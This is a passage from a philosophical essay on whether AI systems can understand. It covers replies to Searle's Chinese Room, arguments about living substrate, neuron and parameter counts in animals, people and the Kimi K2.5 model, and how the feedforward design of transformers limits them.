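The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections with the things they stand for. Searle noted that anyone who makes this reply concedes that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

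The Nonzero essay argues that language models undermine Searle's claim that programs have no semantics, because they represent each word as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, where words with similar meanings are close together. It illustrates this with two dimensions, deadliness and speed. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10), so the rattlesnake is closer to the scorpion (a distance of about 3.2) than to the tiger (about 7.3). Searle could reply that this relates words only to other words, but the essay adds that many models can now recognise an apple through a phone's camera.

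Searle would give the same answer he gave to the robot reply. The camera's picture reaches the model as numbers, and a man in a room could process those numbers without knowing that they came from an apple. This answer again relies on what the man knows, so it doesn't refute the essay. A cell in your visual cortex doesn't know that its signals come from your eyes, but you can still see the apple. The essay is too confident in declaring the Chinese Room dead, but it does show that "only syntax" no longer adequately describes what these programs do.

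In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies the sequence of nerve signals in a Chinese speaker's brain as she understands a story. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right Chinese answer comes out, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle said the program simulates "the wrong things about the brain" because it reproduces the pattern of the signals but not the brain's power to produce intentionality.

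Searle's argument depends most on substrate in the water-pipe example. The pipes reproduce the order and organisation of the signals, so if they lack understanding, the difference must come from something else about neurons, and he didn't say what. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either, so finding no understanding in a valve doesn't tell us whether the whole system understands it. Searle also admitted that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be rational, even "irresistible", to think it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would change his mind on learning that it ran a formal program. But that reason assumes that programs can't produce understanding, which the water-pipe example was meant to help show.

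### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle also argues that we have no more reason to expect understanding from a computer simulation of understanding than to expect milk from a simulation of lactation. A simulated fire won't burn down the neighbourhood, and a simulated rainstorm won't leave anyone wet.

Whether a simulation does the real thing depends on what is being simulated. A commenter on *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* asks whether a simulated calculator adds and multiplies. It does, because a program that simulates every circuit in a pocket calculator and displays 56 when we enter 7 × 8 has multiplied 7 by 8. A simulated cow gives no milk, but a valid proof produced by a simulated mathematician would be as good as any other.

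Intelligence, as the capacity to solve problems and reach goals, depends more on what a system does than on what it is made of. Anil Seth, a prominent defender of the importance of living matter, largely agrees. His paper *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* defines intelligence by what a system can do, and allows that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may be intelligent. He thinks consciousness is different, because a simulation would be guaranteed to be conscious only if computation were enough for consciousness.

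Understanding is harder to classify. If it means grasping how things hang together well enough to explain, infer and handle new cases, then a system that does all this seems to understand rather than imitate understanding. Someone who thinks that understanding also requires experience could still compare it to milk, but the missing ingredient would then be experience. Masley, who thinks that our own thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on felt experience, points out that only people and animals lifted things before there were machines, yet nobody now says that a forklift only simulates lifting.

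Language models are not simulations of brains in Searle's sense, because their developers trained them to predict text and complete tasks, not to reproduce the firing of neurons. Even if a simulated brain couldn't understand, a critic would need a further argument to show that a system that works differently couldn't either.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Philosophers call a mental state multiply realisable if different kinds of physical system can have it. Similarly, a pendulum clock and a quartz watch both tell the time, although they share hardly any parts. Many philosophers adopted functionalism partly because it allows for this variety. It defines a mental state by what it does rather than by what it is made of. A mental state can be multiply realisable even if some materials can't support it.

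A thought experiment supports the idea that a system made of silicon might be able to understand. Surgeons replace one of a woman's neurons with a silicon part that responds to incoming signals exactly as the original did, so her other neurons carry on as before. The surgeons then replace the next neuron, and eventually all 86 billion. At every stage, her brain sends the same commands to her muscles as it would have without the operations.

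Chalmers used this thought experiment to argue that consciousness doesn't depend on living neurons. If it did, her experience would have to fade or vanish while she went on behaving normally and saying that nothing had changed, which he found very implausible. Block objects that this begs the question, because if experience does depend on neurons, replacing them would change it. Seth adds that she might not notice the change.

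Block's objection does not apply to intelligence. The woman can still plan a journey, learn Portuguese and spot the trap in a rental contract, because her brain gives the same commands as before. If intelligence is the capacity to do such things, she is still intelligent. She also still understands, on any account that explains understanding by abilities or by the organisation of an inner model, because the parts still influence one another in the same way. Whether she understands is an open question only on accounts that require experience or living material.

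The replacement argument assumes that the silicon parts work just like neurons, and there are good reasons to doubt that such parts could exist. Seth reports several from the philosopher Rosa Cao and others. For example, neurons use nitric oxide as a signal, and it passes straight through cell membranes, so a replacement part would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some nerve impulses also seem to protect the cell from harmful chemicals, which makes it hard to separate a neuron's signalling from its upkeep. Cao argues that evolution has built many such dependencies into the brain, which probably rule out a silicon replacement.

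But a brain can depend on its material even if intelligence does not. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure computer chips for various functions. Some of the resulting circuits exploited the exact position of components relative to the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. This doesn't mean that the functions themselves require a particular position or temperature. Evolution exploits whatever useful properties the material has, so we would expect a brain to be hard to copy even if something quite different could be as intelligent.

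The replacement argument doesn't show that any existing AI system understands. A language model isn't a copy of a brain, and it may well lack an organisation that understanding requires. If the argument works, critics have to check whether a system has that organisation, rather than object that it is made of silicon.

### What living matter might add

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith makes a more detailed case for living matter than Searle did. He points out that life in cells happens at the scale of millionths of a millimetre, where water molecules hit every larger molecule trillions of times a second. Cells work by nudging this random movement in useful directions. They also use what they sense to keep themselves alive, and their activity continually changes how they will respond next time. Engineers design computers not to change like this unless programmed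 to.

Godfrey-Smith calls his view a kind of functionalism. A robot and a person might both learn and make decisions, but he thinks that if we looked closely enough, their functions would differ in timing, in how they vary from one occasion to the next, and in the countless processes inside cells. He does not think that a robot with all the same functions as a person might lack a mind because it is made of metal.

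His conclusion is only about subjective experience. He sees no reason to think that an ordinary computer could have experience like ours, but he accepts that a system without a metabolism can really perceive, learn, remember and infer. He explicitly rejects Searle's view that a machine only simulates these things. His case about experience has critics. Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that it fails in all its main aims. *Minds, machines, and molecules* (2020) accepts his criteria for the sake of argument and finds that some existing molecular machines meet them, including computers that use random molecular motion.

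Another argument that substrate matters, for intelligence as well as consciousness, is based on energy. All real information processing uses energy, and the amount depends on the material, so some philosophers conclude that information processing depends on the material too. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Chris Eliasmith and Terry Stewart, who work on large computer models of the brain, estimated in 2020 that an artificial network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, or 25 million times as much. An animal that used energy at that rate would starve at once. Speed also depends on the material. A computer made of toilet paper and stones is possible in theory but would be far too slow to be useful.

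These energy requirements help explain why evolution produced brains like ours, and they limit what engineers can build. They don't show that a system with enough energy lacks intelligence. If two translators produce equally good translations, we don't conclude that the one who needs more energy understands less French. The philosophical argument goes from the claim that the material affects how much processing a system can do to the claim that the processing depends on the material. The second claim is true only in the sense that a car's speed depends on its energy source, and both petrol and electric cars can go fast.

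Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal computation" links energy more closely to material. Ordinary computers spend energy on keeping every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, so that the same software gives the same results on any machine. A system could save energy by exploiting the quirks of its own hardware, but it would then lose what it had learned when the hardware failed. Seth suggests that if brains compute at all, they probably compute this way. If so, nobody could upload a person's mind by copying it to a new machine like a file, but that wouldn't stop a machine from learning the same subjects as the person in its own way.

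### Seth's biological naturalism and its critics

Searle called his position biological naturalism. Seth uses the same name for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He thinks perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. The most basic guesses, in his view, are about the body, because an organism must regulate its body to stay alive. He traces this regulation down to single cells, which keep rebuilding their own material. Computers and car factories produce things, but they don't produce themselves. Seth argues that we can't separate what a living thing is from what it does.

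This argument is about consciousness, as Seth says, but he also raises two possibilities about intelligence and understanding. He presents as a provocative suggestion the idea that some forms of intelligence may depend on biological processes that computers can't reproduce well enough. He mentions only in a footnote that genuine understanding may require a body that interacts with its surroundings. A robot has a body, so even if he is right about this, understanding would not require living tissue.

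Several commentators think Seth has not found what is special about life. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but doubts that living things exist to make their sensations predictable. He thinks prediction serves action rather than the other way round. A male funnel-web spider could avoid almost all surprises by staying in his den, but then he would never mate. A coral that releases its eggs at the right moment never finds out that it did well.

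Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, points out that engineers are already building prediction, bodies and brain-like timing into machines. A biological naturalist who relies on such properties may soon have to call some machines conscious, or even alive. One who keeps switching to whatever properties machines still lack is relying on limits that engineers may overcome. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, doubts that anyone can set convincing limits on which materials could support consciousness, because very minimal systems have unexpected abilities and hybrids of evolved and engineered materials exist.

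### Neurons that play Pong

If living brain tissue were enough for understanding, a dish of neurons should be a promising candidate. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that such dishes could learn to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. They grew roughly 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes. Some electrodes stimulated the cells to indicate where the ball was, and the cells' activity in other areas moved the paddle. The cells received a brief, regular stimulus when the paddle hit the ball and an irregular one lasting several seconds when it missed. Rallies got longer as the cells played, but not in cultures that received no such feedback.

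The researchers described the cultures as showing sentience and intelligence. Fuat Balcı and other neuroscientists objected in the same journal that the results didn't justify those words. Part of this dispute is about terminology. Seth notes that Kagan's group uses "sentience" for responsiveness to stimuli and doesn't mean that the cells feel anything. In later work, the group found that its cultures improved faster than some standard learning algorithms when both had the same short time to practise. Since 2025 the company has sold a computer that contains living neurons.

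Learning from so little practice is impressive, and one might reasonably call it a very simple form of intelligence. But the cultures played badly, and a few lines of code that move the paddle towards the ball would easily beat them. Nothing suggests that the cultures understood what a ball or a game is, or that they could apply what they had learned to tennis. They had living cells, metabolism, nitric oxide and whatever other causal powers neurons have, so the right material is not sufficient for understanding.

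The material may still be necessary, since a defender of substrate can say that understanding needs both living neurons and the right organisation, which the dish lacked. The man in Searle's room is a better-known example of living neurons without understanding. He has a normal human brain but understands no Chinese. After five years of lessons, he would understand it. His neurons would still be the same kind of living cell, but their connections would have changed, and that change in organisation explains his new understanding. We have no similar case in which a change of material alone makes the difference.

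### Which property of the material?

Someone who thinks substrate matters can also try to say which property of living tissue is important. But when she explains what that property contributes, she names a function, and we can ask whether something else could perform it. Nitric oxide, for example, might matter because it carries a signal to many neurons at once without following their connections, but another chemical might do the same, and so might a radio signal between chips. Metabolism might matter because it lets a system keep itself going, but a robot might repair itself and find its own power.

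Some functions are defined partly by the material they involve. Seth's example is digestion, which by definition involves real food, so no simulation can digest anything. But food is what a stomach works on, and the stomach itself could still be made of something else. Understanding works on a subject, such as a lease or the fall of an object, and a computer can receive the same lease as a lawyer. Seth concedes that what looks like an intrinsic property of living matter may always turn out to be a function at a finer level of detail. He accepts this because the functions would still be those of living things, but that leaves open whether other materials could perform them.

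The defender's remaining option is to say that the material matters even if it doesn't affect what the system can do. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* finds this position about consciousness possible but poorly supported. If intelligent life has evolved on many planets with different chemistries, it would be a strange coincidence for only beings with our chemistry to be conscious. Once we allow some other materials, we need a reason to exclude silicon. The position also implies that two beings could learn, talk, cooperate and plan equally well even though only one was conscious.

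That last implication is harder to accept for understanding. It would mean that two engineers could explain the same fault, predict what a repair would do and correct each other's mistakes, while only one of them understood the engine, and we could never tell which from their work. We might still say that only one of them had subjective experience, but that would be a claim about consciousness rather than understanding.

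Searle compared understanding with photosynthesis, which suggests a way to test whether a silicon system understands. Chemists know that photosynthesis produces sugar, so they can test whether a new process does the same by checking for sugar. If understanding produces explanations and correct inferences about new cases, we can check a silicon system for those. If it produces something else, anyone who insists that understanding requires living tissue has to say what that is and how they know that other people's brains produce it.

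## Number of neurons

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and people sometimes argue that an AI system couldn't understand anything because it has far fewer. This objection doesn't depend on what the neurons are made of. The strict version claims that anything that understands has at least some number N of neurons, or of parts that do the same job, and that the AI system has fewer. A looser version claims only that intelligence increases with the number of neurons. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the looser claim about animals, people and AI systems, and says that most scientists believe something like it.

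Both versions are incomplete until someone says what to count. The obvious choice is every neuron in the brain. Many researchers prefer to count only the neurons in the cortex because of its role in language and planning. One could also count synapses, whose strengths change with learning.

### Elephants, whales and toddlers

The table gives estimates for several animals. Birds have no cortex like ours, so their second figure is for the pallium, the corresponding part of their brains. The honeybee's second figure is for the mushroom bodies, where bees form associative memories.

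| Animal | Whole brain | Cortex or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 810,000 | 340,000 |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Squirrel monkey | 3.2 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Minke whale | 57.5 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Pilot whale | no agreed figure | 3 to 37 billion |

Elephants rank far above humans in number of neurons if the whole brain counts, but below them if only the cortex does. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) examined the brain of one adult male. The method uses detergent to break the tissue down into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, then stains samples to find what share came from neurons. The elephant had three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. Its cortex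 weighed more than twice as much as a human one but held about a third as many neurons.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had earlier proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum was the best guide to an animal's cognitive abilities. After counting the elephant's, they concluded that the number in the cortex was what mattered. The fact that elephants would otherwise rank first is not a good enough reason to leave out the cerebellum, but there are others. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons in the elephant's cerebellum help it control its trunk or communicate with very low sounds. According to AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), a neuron in the cortex also uses about ten times as much energy as one in the cerebellum, where most neurons are very small. But the cerebellum contributes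 to thought as well as movement, so giving its neurons no weight is also a rough approximation.

People have more cortical neurons than elephants, but possibly not more than pilot whales, which are large dolphins. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37.2 billion neurons in its neocortex, the main part of the cortex, almost twice the human figure from similar methods. They counted about 200 neurons in small tissue samples from each of ten whales and scaled up the result.

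Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, argue that such small samples produce estimates that are much too high. An earlier team had used sampling to estimate that a minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons, after counting at most 215 neurons in each brain. With the detergent method, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found 3.2 billion. For other whales they use a formula that fits the whales' hoofed relatives:

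N = e^17.052 × M^0.6

Here N is the number of cortical neurons and M is brain mass in grams. The brains in the pilot whale study weighed about 3,600 grams on average. For that mass, the formula gives 3.5 billion neurons, less than a tenth of the earlier estimate.

The lower figure is more believable, because the higher one would require pilot whales to pack their neurons far more densely than any related animal with a cortex of that size. Still, the lower figure is a prediction, and the minke whale count comes from half the brain of one animal. Mortensen and colleagues believed the higher figure, and concluded from it that the number of neurons in the neocortex does not explain why people are cognitively superior. If being more intelligent *meant* having more cortical neurons, they would have had to conclude instead that pilot whales are more intelligent than people.

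A neuron in one species may also do less than a neuron in another. A minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter, less branched fibres for receiving signals than a giraffe's, and fewer of the small spines on which many synapses form. All of the whale's cortical neurons also contain a protein associated with producing heat, compared with about a third in its hoofed relatives. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suggest that whale neurons may use much of their energy to keep the brain warm in cold water.

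Counting synapses would take some of these differences into account, but it is harder. *On human nanoscale synaptome* estimates the total by multiplying the number of neurons by the average synapses per neuron and halving the result, because each synapse joins two neurons. With 86 billion neurons and an average of 3,500 synapses each, this gives about 150 trillion, a commonly quoted figure. Both inputs are uncertain, and the average depends on the brain region sampled.

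Synapse count is an awkward criterion even within our own species. In 1979 the neurologist Peter Huttenlocher reported that the density of synapses in part of the frontal cortex peaks at the age of one or two, at about 50% above the adult average. Children then lose many of these synapses as they grow up. A toddler's brain is smaller than her mother's, but not by enough to offset the higher density, so the toddler probably has more synapses in this region, even though her mother is much better at planning a journey or understanding a lease.

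### Bees, parrots and monkeys

A honeybee has about a hundred-thousandth as many neurons as a person. Pfeffer and Wolf (2020), in *Arthropod spatial cognition*, estimate that a worker has 810,000, while *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries* gives 960,000. A bee can find its way to and from food several kilometres away, tell other bees where the food is, and learn to choose flowers by an abstract quality such as symmetry. Pfeffer and Wolf consider bees roughly as capable as some fish and reptiles, which have many more neurons, and conclude that absolute neuron counts are a poor guide to an animal's cognitive power.

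Larger animals need more neurons just to receive signals from a larger skin and control larger muscles. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that considered whether neuron counts should determine how much an animal's welfare matters, lists other influences on how much a brain can process, including the number of connections, the distance between neurons, signal speed and the time a neuron needs before it can fire again. Small brains have an advantage in distance because signals travel less far between neurons.

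Bees can do a great deal with a small number of neurons, but this doesn't show that having more makes no difference. A good test would compare animals that differ in number of neurons and, separately, in brain design. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried this with two birds and two monkeys. The squirrel monkey and the blue-and-yellow macaw each have just over 3 billion neurons, and the owl monkey and the grey parrot have about half as many. Birds' neurons are arranged quite differently from monkeys', so the raters should have separated birds from monkeys if design mattered most, and animals with more neurons from those with fewer if number mattered most.

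The researchers collected reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild. They left out behaviour that involved training or contact with people, and as far as possible removed details that would identify an animal as a bird or a monkey. Eighty-three raters compared the descriptions, including a panel of six, one of whom was the study's author. The main version covered tool use, navigation and choice of shelter, social life, and care of young. Raters scored the "cognitive complexity" of each animal's behaviour, a phrase the researchers chose because people use "intelligence" in many ways. Raters also judged how much evidence each kind of behaviour provided, and the researchers used these judgements to weight the scores.

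Overall, the two animals with more neurons scored higher, and neither birds nor monkeys did better as a group. AI Impacts took this as weak evidence that birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons have similar abilities. One strength of the design is that raters didn't know which animal they were judging, so they could not simply favour monkeys for being like us.

But the result depends almost entirely on tool use. On a ten-point scale, the squirrel monkey scored 3.7 points higher than the owl monkey for tool use, and the macaw scored 3.6 points higher than the grey parrot. Ratings for the other kinds of behaviour showed no statistically significant difference between the two monkeys or between the two birds. The owl monkey and grey parrot scored low because the researchers found no reports of either using tools in the wild, and took the lack of reports to mean that they don't. Grey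 parrots do use tools in captivity, and scientists have studied wild ones relatively little.

Four kinds of animal are also too few to separate the effect of neuron count from the effects of other differences between them. The researchers matched the animals by whole-brain count, although a bird has a larger share of its neurons in the pallium than a monkey has in its cortex. The grey parrot has about 850 million neurons in its pallium and the owl monkey about 440 million in its cortex, so a supporter of the cortical count should have expected the parrot to score clearly higher. But raters gave the parrot higher marks for social life and the monkey higher marks for navigation and shelter.

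### People with fewer neurons

Even the human figure of 86 billion is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces it to the brains of four men. From so few, we can estimate the average for all men only within a range:

mean ± t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation, n is the number of brains and t is a factor that allows for the small sample. With a mean of 86.1 billion, s = 8.1 billion, n = 4 and t = 3.18, the true average probably lies between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women gave a range of 61 to 73 billion, which only just reaches the bottom of the first range, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

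The individual counts in these studies ran from 62 to 95 billion, and none of the nine people had any cognitive impairment. If the counts are accurate, a person can understand things well with two-thirds as many neurons as someone else. Cortical counts vary even more, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* summarises a study in which they ranged from 14.7 to 32 billion. The highest count is more than twice the lowest, and the ratio between the average person and a chimpanzee is similar. Some of this variation may be counting error, but nobody would expect two ordinary adults to differ as much in intelligence as people and chimpanzees do.

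People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found an average correlation of 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If we picked two people at random and guessed that the one with the larger brain had the higher score, we would be right about 58% of the time. Brain size is also an unreliable guide to the number of neurons. Among the five women whose results Goriely obtained, the lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, no known study has checked whether people with higher scores have more neurons, perhaps because counting neurons requires dissolving the brain.

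In 2015 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had sought treatment for dizziness and nausea and turned out to have no cerebellum. She hadn't walked until she was seven, her speech was slurred, and she had a mild intellectual impairment, but she was married, had a daughter, and understood what the doctors said to her. A human cerebellum normally contains about 69 billion neurons. If the rest of her brain was typical, she had about 17 billion, compared with about 28 billion in a chimpanzee. A minimum whole-brain neuron count that excludes chimpanzees would therefore exclude her too.

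Supporters of the cortical count can accept this case, because her cortex was intact. Hemispherectomy is a harder case for them. In this operation, surgeons remove or disconnect one half of the cerebrum, usually to stop severe epilepsy in a child. The remaining half has roughly 8 billion cortical neurons, about as many as Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite for a whole gorilla or orangutan cortex. Many of these patients have intellectual disabilities, but they often had them before surgery. Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues followed patients treated at Johns Hopkins Hospital and found that IQ had changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 whose scores they could compare. In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere in childhood and had good language skills. These six were unusually successful cases, but even one person who can discuss the news with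 half a cortex is enough to refute a strict requirement, because that person understands more than any gorilla with the same number of cortical neurons.

The most famous case of this kind is weaker evidence. In 2007 Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described a 44-year-old French civil servant, married with two children, who went to hospital with weakness in his left leg. Scans showed that fluid had filled most of his skull and left his brain as a thin layer around the edge. Later accounts said that he was missing 90% of his brain. But a scan shows how much space the tissue takes up, and fluid that builds up slowly can compress and stretch tissue as well as destroy it, so we don't know how many neurons he had lost. He also had an IQ of 75, lower than about 95% of people. The British paediatrician John Lorber had earlier reported a mathematics student with similar scans and an IQ of 126, but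 critics likewise doubted how much of the student's brain was really missing. These cases show that a brain can work in a very unusual shape, and perhaps with much less tissue than normal, but not that anyone can think with hardly any neurons.

### What to count in a language model

Applying any of these thresholds to a language model requires deciding which of its parts correspond to neurons. The Astral Codex Ten post treats "more neurons" and "more parameters" as related ways of describing a larger AI system. The two counts are related but very different in size. One example is Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, and whose weights and dimensions it published.

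Sixty of Kimi K2.5's 61 layers contain 385 groups of units, called experts, with 2,048 units in each, for a total of about 47 million units (60 × 385 × 2,048). Each of these layers uses only nine of its experts for any one token, so about 1.1 million units take part. People sometimes make a rough count of a model's units by multiplying its number of layers by the length of the vector that represents each token, which for Kimi K2.5 gives 61 × 7,168 = 437,248. This counts the numbers in the vector, which only carries information between layers, and leaves out the experts' units that work on it.

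Each of these units has three parameters for every number in the vector, two for reading it and one for writing a result back. That is 21,504 parameters per unit, and 47 million such units account for nearly all of the model's trillion parameters. About 32 billion parameters are active for each token.

| What is counted | Number | Comparison with brains |
|---|---|---|
| Layers × vector length | 0.44 million | half as many as a honeybee's neurons |
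| Units used for one token | 1.1 million | slightly more than a honeybee's neurons |
| All units | 47 million | two-thirds as many as a mouse's neurons |
| Parameters used for one token | 32 billion | about as many as a gorilla's neurons |
| All parameters | 1 trillion | 12 times as many as a human's neurons, or 1/150 as many as a human's synapses |

Someone who thinks that understanding requires 86 billion parts could therefore say that Kimi K2.5 is about 1,800 times too small, counting its units, or nearly 12 times larger than it needs to be, counting its parameters. The second figure compares connections with cells. It is fairer to compare units with neurons and parameters with synapses, and on both measures the model is about the size of a mouse brain. A mouse has about 71 million neurons and roughly a trillion synapses, while the model has 47 million units and a trillion parameters.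 A mouse is far better at moving around a building and avoiding capture, but it can't write a program or answer a question about a contract, and Kimi K2.5 can do both.

One might reply that a unit is much simpler than a neuron, so even the comparison with a mouse is too generous to the model. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when a detailed computer model of a neuron from a rat's cortex would fire in response to signals at its many synapses. The networks needed five to eight layers, typically with about a thousand units in total. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a much smaller network could imitate it, so much of the complexity came from how the neuron's branches respond to incoming signals.

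At a thousand units per neuron, Kimi K2.5 would be equivalent to about 47,000 neurons, or half as many as a fruit fly has. But the number of units needed to imitate a neuron depends on the kind of network used. Other researchers later designed an artificial neuron with its own slowly fading memory, which matched the same simulated cell with fewer than ten thousand parameters instead of the millions that earlier networks had needed. Even if we can imitate everything a neuron does, we still don't know how much of it the brain uses for thinking. Imitating a mechanical calculator in full, including the way its gears wear down, might take a thousand units, but doing its sums would take far fewer.

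Even if the fruit fly is the right comparison, the fact that no fly understands a contract doesn't show that the model's apparent understanding is an illusion. The link between number of neurons and intelligence comes from studying animals, and it is loose even there. To extend it to a language model, a critic would need a reason to think that a unit in a network trained on text can contribute no more to understanding a contract than a neuron in a fly. The model's answers are evidence that it can contribute more. Most of a fly's neurons are used for seeing, smelling and flying, and none were trained on legal text.

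### Why more units might help

Among language models that developers train in the same way, larger ones usually do perform better. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's error in predicting text, L, falls with its number of parameters, P, roughly as

L ∝ P^(−0.076)

as long as the model also has enough training data. Doubling the number of parameters therefore reduces the error by about 5%. Differences in training can easily outweigh this. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and answered about 44% of the questions correctly on a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. Llama 3.1 8B, released four years later with 8 billion parameters, got about 67%.

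It isn't obvious why size should help. A larger network can store more facts, but that wouldn't explain why it should be better at an unfamiliar puzzle. The Astral Codex Ten post points out that someone who practises thousands of pattern puzzles will have stored far more patterns than a gifted beginner, but the beginner may still do better.

The post's preferred explanation is crowding. A network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so each unit helps represent several unrelated concepts, which interfere with one another. The interference lessens as the network grows, because two random directions in a d-dimensional space typically overlap by about 1/√d, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The overlap is about 0.32 in 10 dimensions and about 0.01 in the 7,168 dimensions of Kimi K2.5's vectors. A large network can therefore keep a great many concepts nearly separate.

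Size also lets a network fit more complicated relationships. If you draw the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 using n straight lines of equal width, the largest error is 1/(4n²), which is 0.25 for one line and 0.0025 for ten. A common type of unit adds one bend to the line, so a network with too few units can't follow a complicated curve however well its developers train it. A friend quoted in the post adds that having more units than necessary makes learning easier, because many different combinations of them then give nearly the right answer, and training is more likely to find one.

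If these explanations are right, the number of units is one cause of intelligence, and so also a sign of it. Every task presumably requires some minimum number of units, and a network of five certainly can't understand a lease. But we can't infer the minimum for a language model from the human brain, because the minimum depends on how efficiently a system uses its parts. The best way to find out whether a network is large enough is to train it and see what it can do.

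Kimi K2.5 had the same number of units and the same trillion parameters before training as after it. Developers normally start the parameters at random values, and a model in that state produces gibberish until training changes those values.

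## Connectivity, or how the parts are joined

Training changes how strongly a model's units influence one another, so in one sense everybody agrees that connections matter. Some critics argue more specifically that signals in a brain loop back to neurons that helped produce them, while signals in a language model run one way, from input to output. These critics conclude that a model can only react to its input and never thinks about it.

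Douglas Hofstadter, whose book *I Am a Strange Loop* is about what makes a self, was among those who expected loops to be essential. In a 2023 interview quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he would never have thought that "deep thinking" could come out of a network whose neurons fire in only one direction. He said this showed that he had been naive, and did not conclude that the models weren't thinking.

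### Where a language model loops

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are built from layers of attention and units. Within one forward pass, a transformer is feedforward, because higher layers cannot send information to lower ones.

This can cause mistakes. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives an example from a 2025 conversation with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user told the model that Fred had taken the day off work, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank. When the user asked what Fred should wear on his feet, the model gave advice about river banks. When the user then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine at this bank, the model said it was highly likely.

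Research on a smaller model suggests why. Its lower layers left the word "bank" ambiguous, and only its higher layers identified it as a riverbank. As the model processed later words, its lower layers couldn't use that result, so they relied on the usual association between banks and cash machines. Mozer and colleagues note that newer models make this error much less often, but they think it reveals a limitation of the design.

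The software that runs the model adds each new token to the input for the next pass, so the result of the highest layer does reach the lowest layer, one token later. This loop carries little information per token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072, while a single vector inside Kimi K2.5 holds 7,168 numbers, which take up 114,688 bits at 16 bits each.

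Later passes can also use intermediate results from earlier ones. At each layer, the software stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. Attention uses the keys to find relevant tokens and the values to take information from them. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) explains that keys and values are usually stored so that the network has to compute them only for the newest token. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) argues that the stored keys and values also serve as the system's internal state, because together with the next token they determine what the model does next.

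A commenter on the Hofstadter interview compared a language model to someone with amnesia who forgets all his thoughts whenever he utters a word and remembers only what he said. This is too strong, because later passes can use some of the stored results. If layer 20 has computed that "bank" means a river bank, later passes can use that result from layer 21 upwards, though not at layer 5. But the stored keys and values hold nothing private, since the network would compute the same ones if it read the same text again from the beginning.

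The claim that a model only reacts is therefore plausible for one forward pass but misleading for a longer task. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, a 2014 paper on a theory that gives loops a central role, contrasts feedforward networks, in which the current input determines everything, with systems that can act on their own internal states and goals. But much of a language model's input is its own earlier output. A model reviewing a lease may write that it should check clause 19 before clause 4, then read this back and do so, although no user told it to.

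Having the loop doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. In an example from Mozer and colleagues, Gemini 3 (Fast) had to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60 and to 41, and then "higher" to 70. A version that writes a chain of thought chose 42 and wrote it down, but answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. Both models contradicted text they could read back, so a missing connection can't fully explain their errors.

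A chain of thought sends more of a model's conclusions back through the loop. Mozer and colleagues think this is fine for a calculus problem but wasteful for something people do automatically, such as remembering how two characters in a novel are related. Engineers can also build a wider loop into the network. *T²MLR* (2026) does this by feeding a result from the middle layers at one token into an earlier layer at the next.

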